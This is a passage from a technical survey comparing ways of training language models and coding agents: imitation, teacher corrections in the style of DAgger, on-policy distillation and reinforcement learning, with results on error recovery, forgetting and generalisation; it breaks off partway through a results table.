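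Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer showed no self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that RL may have trained these models to solve the task rather than continue the pattern, or that it may help to keep only the earlier answers in the conversation and drop the reasoning behind them. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The researchers read the reasoning and found that it didn't refer back to earlier answers. Deleting old turns helped models that didn't reason, while asking models to check their own work had mixed results.

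Deleting the history keeps a model's old errors from influencing its later steps, but it also keeps the model from noticing and repairing them, as Pushkin and Abbé (2026) show in *LEAD*. They had reasoning models solve Checkers Jumping, a puzzle about swapping two rows of pieces, by making each move in a separate call that contained only the current board. The error rate was low on most moves but exceeded 50% on a few, often because the model lost count of a long row of identical pieces. Taking a majority vote didn't solve this, because the model kept making the same mistake.

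Some context helped on these hard moves. On one puzzle, GPT-5.2 got the hardest move right half the time when it started there, and every time when it started two moves earlier and worked forward. Pushkin and Abbé's method combines such short runs. In a version of the puzzle with 12 pieces on each side, it raised o4-mini's success rate from 16% with voting alone to 56%. These results show that a correct history can help a model as much as a flawed one can hurt it. The failure to recover isn't evidence about teacher forcing, because it came from the way the researchers split up the task.

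### Reasoning models and wrong drafts

Reasoning doesn't always protect a model from mistakes in its context. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models difficult problems along with one or two incorrect solutions, and told them to check each solution before writing their own. The table averages the results over four sets of competition mathematics problems.

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft |
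|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.8% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5 | 86.0% | 83.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.7% | 46.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.7% | 17.5% |

The strongest models lost only two or three points, and the weakest in the table lost about two-thirds of its accuracy. Telling the models that the draft was wrong didn't restore their performance on most tasks. In a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24, their new solutions still resembled the wrong one in structure. GPT-OSS-20B did badly even when it had correctly judged the draft to be wrong.

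The models in Sinha and colleagues' task could recalculate the total from the original words without looking at their earlier answers. Here, models had to read a whole flawed argument to check it, which may be why reasoning protected them less. Most of the drafts also came from other models, so the table measures sensitivity to mistakes in general. In a separate test, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell from round to round as it revised its own answers, while taking a majority vote over independent answers steadily improved accuracy.

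A model that reliably solves a problem may still fail it after mistakes earlier in the conversation. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compared how often models solved each problem with and without such mistakes. After two mistaken turns, the correlation was 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only 0.13 for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1's success on a problem in a clean conversation therefore only weakly predicted its success after mistakes.

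### Adding mistakes to the training text

If clean text is the problem, developers could add mistakes and corrections to it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) gives evidence that this helps. It compares how often a model still reaches the right result when the same error is placed in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. The "blind spot" is the share of the model's success that disappears when the error is its own. For example, a model that succeeds 80% of the time in the first case and 28% in the second has a blind spot of 65%. The average across 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5%, while reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

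Tsui traces this blind spot to the training data. In four common fine-tuning collections, the typical example contained none of the words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two collections written by reasoning models, it contained 30 and 170. Fine-tuning one small model on 5,306 examples from the first of these two reduced its blind spot by 76%. But adding "Wait" after the error, with no training, reduced the models' average blind spot by 89%, so they could already correct many errors and mainly needed a prompt to do so.

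These were planted errors, and a model's real mistakes are harder to catch. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made and presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4% to 11% of them.

In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tested whether practice on planted errors teaches models to correct their own. They trained small models on worked solutions to multiplication and Sudoku problems. They inserted errors in a fifth of the solutions and followed each error with an admission of the mistake and the correct step. They trained the models to write the admission and the correction, but not the error itself.

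After this training, a version of Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of planted errors in Sudoku, but only 8% of the errors that the same model made when trained on clean solutions. On multiplication it recognised 78% of these natural errors, but corrected only 40%. The planted errors were realistic, since random sampling from the error generator reproduced at least 95% of the natural multiplication errors exactly. But a planted error can fall on a step that the model would normally get right, while a natural one falls where the model is already likely to go wrong. Kumar and colleagues' imitation-trained models similarly corrected old mistakes better than new ones.

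Training on someone else's mistakes can therefore teach a model to look for errors without teaching it to fix its own. DAgger-style correction and RL expose a model to its own mistakes, while imitating clean text or a critic's complete rewrite does not. Expert iteration exposes the model only to those of its mistakes that it repaired or that didn't affect the result.

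## Do corrections or scores train better agents over many steps?

An AI agent works in turns. In each turn, the model writes some reasoning and a command, and a program runs the command and adds the result to the context for the next turn. Fixing a bug in a large codebase can take 80 turns of reading files, editing code and running tests. A wrong edit changes both the code and the context, so early mistakes affect later turns. Long tasks also make it harder to tell which actions contributed to the result.

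### One score for a whole run

In most coding tasks the only score comes at the end, when a program tests the finished code. A common form of GRPO for agents, which *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) describes, copies that score to every turn. If run *i* has *S*ᵢ turns and a final score *R*ᵢ, and the group has *M* turns in total, every token in the run gets the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma},\qquad \mu=\frac{1}{M}\sum_i S_iR_i$$

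where σ is the standard deviation of the copied scores. Suppose one run succeeds in 20 turns and three others fail after 60 turns each. The average μ is 0.1 and σ is 0.3, so every turn of the successful run gets +3 and every turn of the failed runs gets −0.33. The penalty falls equally on a turn that found the right file and on the turn that broke the code, a problem that Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, set out to fix.

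With enough runs these errors average out, because useful actions appear more often in successful runs. But this can take many runs. Suppose a better choice at turn 12 raises the chance of success from 10% to 30%. Telling the two choices apart with reasonable confidence takes about 60 runs, half with each choice and all reaching turn 12 in the same situation. A teacher who knows the better command can supply it after one run.

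Developers can also score each turn separately. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes networks that predict the final score from each point in a run, critics with access to information hidden from the agent, and language models that score every turn. These methods all add information, but just redistributing the final score among turns doesn't seem to help. *Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) reports that concentrating the score on turns that showed progress worked as badly as concentrating it on random turns, and that spreading it evenly worked better. In 98% of those runs, the measure of progress changed at only one turn, so it gave little guidance about the others.

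### Correcting an agent partway through a task

DAgger's guarantee depends on a teacher labelling situations that the student reached itself. Researchers have adapted this idea to language-model agents in several ways, which differ in who acts and what the student learns from.

| Method | Who acts | What the student trains on |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-by-turn mixing | Student or teacher, chosen at random each turn | The teacher's action for every turn |
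| Student start, teacher finish | The student up to a random turn, then the teacher | Usually the teacher's turns only |
| On-policy distillation | The student throughout | The student's own tokens, weighted by the teacher's probabilities |

Li and colleagues used turn-by-turn mixing, as in the original DAgger. They started the teacher's chance of acting on each turn at 1 and lowered it by 0.2 each round, stopping at 0.6, so the teacher took most of the turns throughout training. Even at 0.6, the student has only about a 1% chance of taking all of any given five consecutive turns. It therefore gets plenty of practice recovering from short lapses, but much less recovering from long runs of its own mistakes.

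Letting the teacher finish the task exposes the student to longer stretches of the teacher's work. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) let the student act until a random turn between 0 and 30, then handed the task to a stronger model as the teacher. They rewrote the history in the teacher's format and didn't tell it that another model had done the earlier work. In one run, the student failed to find a bug in 29 turns, and the teacher then found it, wrote a fix and tested it.

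Because the teacher completes the task, the researchers could test the result and keep only successful runs, which combines correction with a score. They trained the student on the teacher's turns and used the student's turns only as context. They acknowledge that the method loses DAgger's guarantee, because the teacher partly determines the situations that arise after the handover.

### Turning a teacher's probabilities into a reward

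In on-policy distillation, the student does the whole task and the teacher only reads the result. For each token *y* that the student wrote in context *c*, the weight is

$$w(c,y)=\log\pi_T(y\mid c)-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid c)$$

where π_T is the teacher's policy and π_θ the student's. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the weight is −2.3 and training makes the token less likely. If the student gave it 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.9, the weight is +1.1. The weight is zero when they agree.

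Averaged over the student's own tokens, this weight is the negative of the KL divergence from student to teacher. Training on the weighted tokens reduces that divergence, as its gradient in a fixed context shows:

$$-\nabla D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_T)=\sum_y \nabla\pi_\theta\,(\log\pi_T-\log\pi_\theta)-\sum_y\pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[w\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta\big]$$

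The second sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to one.

This is a form of RL, because the student's own tokens are the targets and each gets a number. That makes the reward dense, unlike a single reward for the whole run. Developers can run the method with ordinary RL code by replacing the advantage with *w*. The method is also a form of correction, because the student can bring the divergence to zero only by matching the teacher in every situation the student gets into.

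The correction is still less direct than a rewrite, because a negative weight marks a token as a poor choice without indicating a better one. A better token gets a positive weight only if the student happens to write it, so some versions compare the two models' probabilities for a hundred or more candidate tokens at each position.

*On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an example of how the weights assign credit. The student was asked how many whole ice cubes are left in a hot frying pan. The answer is none, because they melt, but the student treated the question as arithmetic. The teacher's probabilities penalised the tokens that began this mistaken approach, but not the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from the text before it.

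The same example shows a weakness. Each weight measures agreement with the teacher on the next token and doesn't account for what happens afterwards, so if the teacher would also continue a bad plan, the weights don't show that the plan is bad.

### DAgger against distillation, imitation and RL

Li and colleagues compared these methods on SWE-Gym, a collection of real software problems with tests. They used Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters as students and Qwen3-Coder, a 30-billion-parameter coding model, as the teacher. They tested on 100 held-out SWE-Gym tasks and on SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of 500 real problems, of which 466 would run on their system. The table shows the share of tasks each model solved.

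| Training | 4B, held-out SWE-Gym | 4B, SWE-bench Verified | 8B, held-out SWE-Gym | 8B, SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 11.2% | 2.0% | 7.7% |
| GRPO | 8.0% | 11.6% | 4.0% | 8.2% |
| SFT on the teacher's runs | 15.0% | 22.9% | 12.0% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 16.0% | 23.4% | 16.0% | 26.2% |
| Student start, teacher finish | 16.0% | 24.5% | 17.0% | 27.3% |
| Turn-by-turn mixing (DAgger) | 17.0% | 27.3% | 19.0% | 29.8% |

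On SWE-bench Verified, the DAgger method beat GRPO by 15.7 points with the smaller student and 21.6 with the larger. It beat SFT by 4.4 and 6.4 points, respectively, and distillation by 3.9 and 3.6.

The DAgger method's lead over GRPO is the largest and the hardest to interpret. GRPO trained on 293 tasks, while the DAgger method used 2,338. GRPO made more attempts, about 7,000 compared with at most 2,560, but it repeated them on its smaller set of tasks and had no teacher. Its tasks came from an existing set of moderately difficult problems, chosen so that groups of attempts would include both successes and failures. GRPO did little for these weak students on that set, but how much a wider range of tasks would have helped is unknown. Li and colleagues leave GRPO out of their comparison by sample size because the sample budgets don't match.

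SFT also had less data in the main comparison because it used only the 684 teacher runs that passed the tests, while the DAgger method kept any run that ended in a valid submission. The researchers therefore compared the 4B models again with equal numbers of training samples, on 100 of the SWE-bench problems. With about 3,000 samples, the DAgger method solved 20% and distillation solved 13%. With more data, DAgger rose to 26%, while SFT peaked at 20% and then fell to 19%.

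Distillation is the fairest comparison in the main table, because it used the same number of rounds, tasks and training passes as DAgger. The smaller student solved 18 more problems with DAgger than with distillation, and the larger student solved 17 more. The sampling error on each result is about two percentage points, so the lead is only suggestive, though it is similar at both sizes.

The students' own runs also gave evidence of distribution shift. In situations the 4B student had reached, SFT first reduced the KL divergence between student and teacher from about 0.27 to 0.10, but further training on the teacher's runs raised it to 0.126. With DAgger, it stayed near 0.10.

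SFT seems to have improved the 4B model's results much more by teaching it to submit a solution than by teaching it to find the right fix. Before training, the model submitted a solution on only 52% of problems, and SFT raised this to 98%. The share of submitted solutions that were correct was 21% before training, 23% after SFT, 24% after distillation and 28% after DAgger. These figures may understate the improvement in skill, since the untrained model may have submitted mainly on easier problems.

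### Runs that pass the tests but make bad training data

Lauffer and colleagues measured distribution shift in a different way. They ran student and teacher models repeatedly on ten problems and used another model to convert the history at each turn into a list of numbers representing its content. They used the centre and spread of these numbers to calculate the distance between the students' histories and the teacher's. The distance dipped slightly until about turn 10, then rose sharply until turn 30 and more slowly after that. The students had already trained on this teacher's runs, so imitation hadn't stopped their histories from diverging from the teacher's. However, the measure can't distinguish mistakes from harmless differences in style or approach.

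The corrections helped students of two sizes. The 7-billion-parameter student went from 13.3% to 17% on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of problems. The table shows the 32-billion-parameter student's results on SWE-bench Verified, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the teacher.

| Training data for the 32B student | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No further training | 31.2% |
| 3,000 full teacher runs | 36.0% |
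| 961 corrected runs and 961 full teacher runs | 39.0% |
| 961 corrected runs and 2,000 full teacher runs | 40.0% |
| The same, without removing repetitive runs | 36.4% |
| The same, also imitating the student's turns | 31.8% |

Replacing some full teacher demonstrations with corrections worked better than adding more demonstrations. A student trained on 1,922 runs, split evenly between demonstrations and corrections, solved 23 more of the 500 problems than a student trained on 2,000 demonstrations. The mixture also beat corrections alone in early experiments, possibly because an agent still needs to see how a competent run begins.

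Every run in these datasets passed the tests, but some still made poor training data because they repeated the same command or read file after file without doing anything else. Lauffer and colleagues removed runs with three identical actions in a row or at least 20 consecutive file-reading commands. This filter removed fewer than 4% of the larger student's runs, yet leaving them in lowered its score by 3.6 points. Without the filter, the smaller student fell to 11%, worse than before training. An outcome score would reward these runs too, as it rewards lucky solutions in mathematics.

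Training the larger student on its own turns removed almost all the benefit, even though those runs succeeded after the teacher took over. Training it only on runs it had completed successfully by itself, a single round of expert iteration, also made it much worse.

Corrections seemed to help slightly more when they began later in a run. Students trained on corrections that began in turns 16 to 30 solved 32.6% of problems, compared with 31.0% for turns 0 to 6. The difference is eight problems, so this is weak evidence.

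### What a teacher costs

Turn-by-turn mixing requires the teacher to write an action at every turn, even when the student acts. Letting the teacher finish a run takes fewer calls, but developers also pay for the runs they discard. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) counts both costs, as well as the cost of reading the student's history, which the teacher has to process in full when it first takes over. On later turns, the teacher can reuse most of that processing, and cached text typically costs about a tenth as much as new text. A few teacher turns in a row are therefore better value than one turn in each of many runs.

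On a set of 70 command-line tasks, adding three-turn corrections beat the best result from full demonstrations by 5.4 points and cut the estimated teacher cost by 83%. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is wide, from 0.4 to 10.4 points. Single-turn corrections did 7.8 points worse than three-turn ones, perhaps because one turn is too short to show a recovery. In a question-answering task, asking the teacher to continue only the runs the student had failed reduced the teacher's cost by 30%.

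Distillation takes less teacher compute, since the teacher processes a finished run in one pass and generates no text. But it needs the teacher's token probabilities, which companies often don't release for their best models. *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proposes learning from such closed models through communication. Even with an open teacher, storing its probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position takes too much memory for long runs, so developers keep only some of them.

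Sampling is also slow, because an agent has to wait for searches and tests. *TurnOPD* (2026) found that distillation over full runs can waste computation on late turns that teach the student little. Weak students make this worse, since their runs often go wrong early and the teacher then corrects steps in runs that can no longer succeed. Weak students can also make training unstable, as Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation*. If a student writes a token with probability 0.2 and the teacher gives it one in a million, the weight is −12.2, and a few such tokens can dominate an update. Part of their remedy is to start some answers with the teacher's text, which keeps the student closer to situations the teacher would normally encounter.

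A teacher may also have information that the student lacks. If the teacher can see that a key is in the third drawer, it will go straight there, and the student can't learn why. *Better than Your Teacher* (2024) calls this the realizability gap and tries to balance the teacher's extra information against what the student could work out.

The extra detail in a correction helps only if the teacher can do the task well, and a model is sometimes better at judging actions than at choosing them. *Policy Improvement using Language Feedback Models* (2024) compared using a language model to label an agent's steps with better actions, as in DAgger, with using it to identify which steps had been productive. With the same number of examples, training on the judgments produced better agents on every benchmark.

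### Comparisons with matched data

Later studies control the comparison more carefully. *SWE-OPD* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the same 5,000 tasks, the same tools and the same number of runs for imitation and distillation. *Collect for Coverage, Replay with Evidence* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained each method three times from the same student. All the results below are on SWE-bench Verified.

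| Training | He and colleagues, Qwen3.5 | Hou and colleagues, Qwen3.5 | Hou and colleagues, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.9% | 53.2% | 10.8% |
| SFT on teacher runs | 54.8% | 54.7% | 17.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 60.5% to 61.7% | 56.3% | 18.7% |

Distillation beat SFT each time. SFT helped the weak older student most and did little or nothing for the newer ones, which could probably already finish a task. He and colleagues note that their imitation data included the teacher's failed runs, and that keeping only the successful ones would probably have closed part of the gap. They also report 59.2% for RL, which is below distillation, but they don't describe RL as one of the matched methods.

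Fresh runs mattered less than the theory might suggest. In another experiment, He and colleagues collected runs from the student once, before training, and had the teacher score them once. This reduced computing by 59% for the smaller of two students and 73% for the larger, and both still improved on all three benchmarks. Kumar and colleagues had found that practice on old mistakes transferred poorly to new ones, but He and colleagues' students may have changed too little during training for their old runs to become outdated.

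Hou and colleagues combined several of these ideas. The student starts some runs and the teacher finishes them, then picks the turns that later events showed to be important. During training, the current student writes a new response at one of those turns, and the teacher scores it using its own probabilities, without running the command. The Qwen3.5 student reached 59.5% with this method, compared with 56.3% for ordinary distillation and 57.7% for a version that trains on one random turn of each fresh run. The method also took 45% less time than the one-turn version. Using only histories from the teacher, without choosing among turns, gave 53.7%, barely better than no training. Because the method changed both the histories and the choice of turns, the gain may come from either.

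*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* comes closest to a matched test of corrections against RL. In a question-answering task, GRPO, an RL method, needed about 4.5 times as much computing as brief corrections to reach the same accuracy, with the teacher's cost converted into computing time. But the task allowed at most five turns, so the result is weak evidence about long ones. In ALFWorld, a text-based game of household chores that allows 50 turns, brief corrections took 0.67 GPU-hours and raised success in unfamiliar rooms from 71.5% to 77.2%. Distillation reached at most 72.9% in 9.9 GPU-hours. The researchers had already trained the ALFWorld teacher with RL on the full set of training tasks, and the GPU-hours leave that training out. In that game, corrections passed on a skill that a model had first learned from scores, and doing so took little additional computing.

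## Does the benefit come from the score or from using the model's own samples?

RL usually differs from SFT in two ways. It trains on scores, which can lower an answer's probability as well as raise it, and it trains on text the model has just written, while ordinary SFT imitates text from another source. When RL does better, either difference could be the reason, so researchers have compared methods that change only one of them.

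| | Text from another source | The model's own fresh samples |
|---|---|---|
| Only raises good answers | SFT on a teacher's answers | Imitating current successes |
| Also lowers bad answers | Training on stored good and bad answers | GRPO |

Much of this research measures forgetting, the loss of old abilities while a model learns a new task. A developer who trains a model to warn about liver disease doesn't want it to get worse at arithmetic or at refusing dangerous requests.

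### Learning one task without losing others

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. They compared SFT with GRPO, which used a reward of 1 or 0 and no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models under different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between improving the new skill and preserving scores on unrelated tests. Those scores barely changed with RL as the new skill improved, but fell with SFT. The drop was sharpest when the model was trained on mathematics, where even small gains came with large losses.

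The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the trained and starting models on the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues took a small network that had learned to recognise digits and clothing, and trained it further to name any digit of the same parity as the one pictured, so "2" was a correct answer for a picture of a 4. They then measured how much it forgot about clothing. SFT taught one arbitrary choice among the correct labels, while RL rewarded all of them. The divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever method they used. In the language models it explained 71%.

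SFT on the correct labels calculated to change the network least caused less forgetting than RL did, and SFT on an RL-trained model's outputs matched RL. Imitation therefore doesn't have to cause more forgetting than RL if the targets are close to what the model would have produced anyway. Of the four kinds of training in the table above, those that used fresh samples from the model changed it less, whether or not they penalized wrong answers.

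### Why an outside target moves a model further

Karan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Finetuning with Sampling*, give a short calculation that helps explain this. Let *p* be the starting model, *Z* its probability of answering correctly, and *p_C* the target of rejection sampling, which is *p* with its wrong answers removed. Any policy π that always answers correctly satisfies

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p)=-\log Z+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p_C)$$

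because *p* equals *Z* times *p_C* on every correct answer. The term −log *Z* is the unavoidable cost of becoming always right. The other term is the cost of choosing among correct answers differently from the starting model.

The model in the earlier example starts a problem with a common valid method (probability 0.65), a rare valid method (0.05) or a mistake (0.30). Removing the mistake and keeping the proportions of the other two gives a divergence of 0.36 from the original model. Always using the common method gives 0.43, and always using the rare one gives 3.00. A teacher who always demonstrates the rare method moves the model about eight times as far as necessary, even though every demonstration is correct.

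Giving every correct answer the same score does not push the model to change their relative probabilities. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, policy-gradient RL ends at the always-correct policy closest to the starting policy. Lambert classifies this effect as implicit regularization because it limits change without an explicit penalty.

### Forward and reverse KL

KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first. Forward KL, *D*(target‖model), is large when the model rarely produces outputs the target often produces. Reverse KL, *D*(model‖target), is large when the model often produces outputs the target rarely produces.

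Suppose a target policy writes a formal letter 49.5% of the time, a casual one 49.5%, and a clumsy mixture of the two 1%. The table compares two models to this target.

| Model | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| One third of each kind | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| 98% formal, 1% casual, 1% mixed | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Forward KL favours the model that covers both peaks, even though a third of its letters are clumsy, while reverse KL favours the model that puts almost all its probability on one peak.

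SFT minimises forward KL from the teacher's answers. As Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, explain, RL with a KL penalty of weight β minimises reverse KL from the target

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where π₀ is the starting model and *r* the reward. At their setting of β = 0.05, a reward of 1 multiplies an answer's relative weight by *e*²⁰, or about 485 million. The target is then almost exactly the starting model with its wrong answers removed, unless correct answers are extremely rare.

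Chen and colleagues compared forgetting under forward and reverse KL in a simulation where a large peak stood for old knowledge and a small one for the new task. When the model had only one peak, it lost 0.70 of its overlap with the old peak under reverse KL and 0.64 under forward KL. One might expect more forgetting under reverse KL, since it penalizes a missed peak only lightly. But when the model had two peaks, it lost 0.12 under forward KL and almost nothing under reverse KL. Under reverse KL, the model moved its spare peak to the new task and left the old one in place.

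Language models produce many kinds of text, so the version with two peaks is probably more realistic. But the simulation changed both the data and the direction of the divergence. The model trained with forward KL saw samples only from the new peak, as in SFT on a new task, so nothing in its data would preserve the old peak. The model trained with reverse KL also began to forget the old peak when the new one was far away.

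### Fresh samples and stale ones

Chen and colleagues also trained four Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles. They measured losses in performance on the other tasks and on a mathematics test and two safety tests. The table gives changes in percentage points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A negative loss is a slight improvement.

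| New task | SFT on a 70B model's answers: gain | SFT: loss elsewhere | REINFORCE: gain | REINFORCE: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 17.8 | 7.7 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 8.6 | −0.1 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 7.5 | −0.8 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

REINFORCE, an older form of RL, was used here with the raw reward of 1 or 0 without subtracting an average, so wrong answers got a weight of zero instead of a negative weight. The model forgot little but learned much less arithmetic than it did with GRPO. Negative weights seem to have mattered more for learning the new task than for keeping old abilities. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except when the Llama models learned to follow instructions.

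Some of the damage from SFT was extreme. Before training, the Llama model's chat answers won 41.6% of comparisons with GPT-4's. The win rate fell to 0% after SFT on arithmetic puzzles, but was 42.0% after GRPO.

Training a model on its own samples wasn't enough to prevent forgetting when all the samples were drawn before training began. The researchers sampled five answers per question from the starting model and trained it on the correct ones for two passes. When the smallest Llama model learned general knowledge this way, it lost 34.6 points elsewhere, more than the 28.9 it lost by imitating the 70-billion-parameter model. But when two Qwen models drew new samples before each pass, most of the forgetting disappeared, and they matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary SFT on the new task.

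The formula above applies to the starting model's full range of correct answers. Training repeatedly on a few stored answers can make the model favour those answers. For the smallest Llama model, this produced a KL divergence of 39.3, compared with 4.1 for GRPO.

Divergence also predicts forgetting less reliably than Shenfeld and colleagues suggest. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between the two across the models, methods and tasks they checked. When the smallest Qwen model learned general knowledge, imitating the larger model caused three times as much divergence as imitating its own stored answers, but slightly less forgetting.

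### How a teacher's style can cause wrong answers

A correct demonstration also contains a choice of wording. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin et al., 2026) studies whether imitating wording can by itself cause errors. In its mathematical model, each question has one right answer, yes or no, which several tokens can express. SFT copies the teacher's choice of token, while RL rewards any token with the right meaning.

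For the same question and model, SFT and RL push the meaning of the answer in the same direction, but RL's push equals SFT's multiplied by the model's current chance of being right. They also differ in how they affect style. If the model starts with no preference among equivalent tokens, RL doesn't give it one, while SFT teaches it the teacher's preference.

Raising the score of one wording can change the meaning of the answer, because the model outputs whichever single token scores highest. Suppose "no" is correct, and every way of saying no scores 1.2 while every way of saying yes scores 1.0. If a teacher on a new task almost always writes "yep" for yes but varies how it says no, imitation might raise the score of "yep" by 0.5 on similar questions, to 1.5. The model would then answer "yep" to a question it used to get right.

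Liang and colleagues prove that this can make SFT forget a perfectly learned task while RL keeps it. The proof requires the new task's questions to lean towards a feature irrelevant to the right answer, such as a topic, and the teacher's style preference to be stronger for one answer than the other. In simulations of average updates, the gap between SFT and RL disappeared when the questions had no such lean or the teacher had no style preference. The gap is also temporary in theory, because SFT with small enough steps eventually removes the errors. The proof covers one-token answers from a simple linear model, so it doesn't show how much forgetting in language models comes from style.

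### Does SFT only memorise?

The best-known claim about SFT and RL is about new situations. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested models on a card game and on navigating real streets, then changed the rules or the visual conditions. Only what the models learned through RL carried over to the changed versions. The models still needed some SFT before RL so that they would answer in a consistent format.

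Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, traced much of this failure to training prompts that never varied. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right". They then tested it with prompts that renamed the commands. The table shows the share of puzzles solved, including on a trick test where the prompt renamed the commands but the scorer accepted only the old names.

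| Training | Original puzzle | Commands renamed to arbitrary symbols | Larger grid, two boxes | Trick test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 98% | 0% | 19% | 93% |
| With varied command names | 91% | 84% | 9% | 0% |
| With written reasoning | 100% | 22% | 28% | 3% |
| With both | 100% | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| RL after brief SFT | 90% | 55% | 10% | 0% |

The model trained only on answers could solve the puzzle, but it ignored the new names because the names had never changed in training. Varying the names fixed this, and adding worked reasoning helped with harder puzzles. The same combination did better than RL on most versions of the card game, though RL did better with five cards on a Llama model.

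Scores still contributed to SFT's success in this comparison, because the worked reasoning came from a model that had already trained on each task with RL, and a filter removed its wrong solutions. The RL baseline may also have been weak, since the Llama model trained with RL solved only 43% of even the original Sokoban puzzles.

In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked at the amount and source of the data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on 12 other kinds of reasoning. RL raised the average on those from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per question did worse than RL, whether the solutions came from a stronger model or from the RL-trained one. The RL-trained model's solutions worked better than the stronger model's.

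But RL had used eight attempts per question. SFT came close to RL when it used as many correct solutions as RL had found, about 39,000. It matched RL when it also imitated about 98,000 wrong attempts, perhaps because many of them contained useful steps. Training on a mixture of 90% data from the RL-trained model and 10% from the stronger model did better than RL. The larger datasets included more of the rare solution methods, and models trained on them used those methods more on other tasks.

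On another model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture had no clear lead over RL, scoring 42.6 to RL's 42.5. Some of the original gap may also reflect answer format. After SFT on the stronger model's solutions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test where guessing among ten options would give about 10%. This suggests the model often failed to give its answer in the expected form.

GRPO learns nothing from questions the model always or never solves, so RL also filters its training questions. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering SFT data to close the gap with RL in models that process images and text. Good data can therefore remove much of SFT's disadvantage, but in the experiments by Lin, Hou and their colleagues, most of the good data came from RL.

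### Correction in the model's own words

Self-distillation tests whether a model can learn from corrections without imitating anyone else's text. The same model plays student and teacher. The student answers unaided, and the teacher reads that answer with extra information in its context, such as a demonstration, a known answer or feedback on an attempt. If *c* is the extra information, the teacher's probability for the next token *v* is

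$$\pi(v\mid x,\,y_{<t},\,c)$$

where *x* is the question and *y*₍<*t*₎ is what the student has written so far. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, as in on-policy distillation. Suppose the student writes that a painkiller "is safe", giving "safe" a probability of 0.6. If the same model gives "safe" only 0.2 after reading a doctor's answer, training makes that word less likely. The doctor's answer informs the correction, but the student never has to imitate its wording.

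In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) show the teacher a demonstration and ask for its own response. They found that this was enough to stop it from copying the demonstration word for word. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) distinguishes this method, which is for teaching new knowledge and skills, from a similar one that shows the teacher the correct answer to a mathematics problem. *iSDFT* (2026) points out that the demonstration method treats the teacher's probabilities as the complete target, and proposes controlling how far the student moves towards them.

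Karan and colleagues use ordinary SFT but change the expert's answers. Their method cuts a draft at a random point and has the model continue it in its own words, with the expert's solution in view. It then compares the old and new versions by their probability under the model without the solution, corrected for how likely the model with the solution was to write each. It always keeps a new version that does better on this comparison, and sometimes keeps one that does worse. Repeating this many times moves the answer towards the model's own way of writing and is meant to preserve the expert's information.

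The table shows accuracy on the new task and average accuracy on tests of older abilities. The chemistry and medicine results come from a 7-billion-parameter model, and the mathematics results come from a 3-billion-parameter one.

| Training | Chemistry: new | Chemistry: old | Medicine: new | Medicine: old | Mathematics: new | Mathematics: old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 59.7% | 35.3% | 59.7% | 31.5% | 42.2% |
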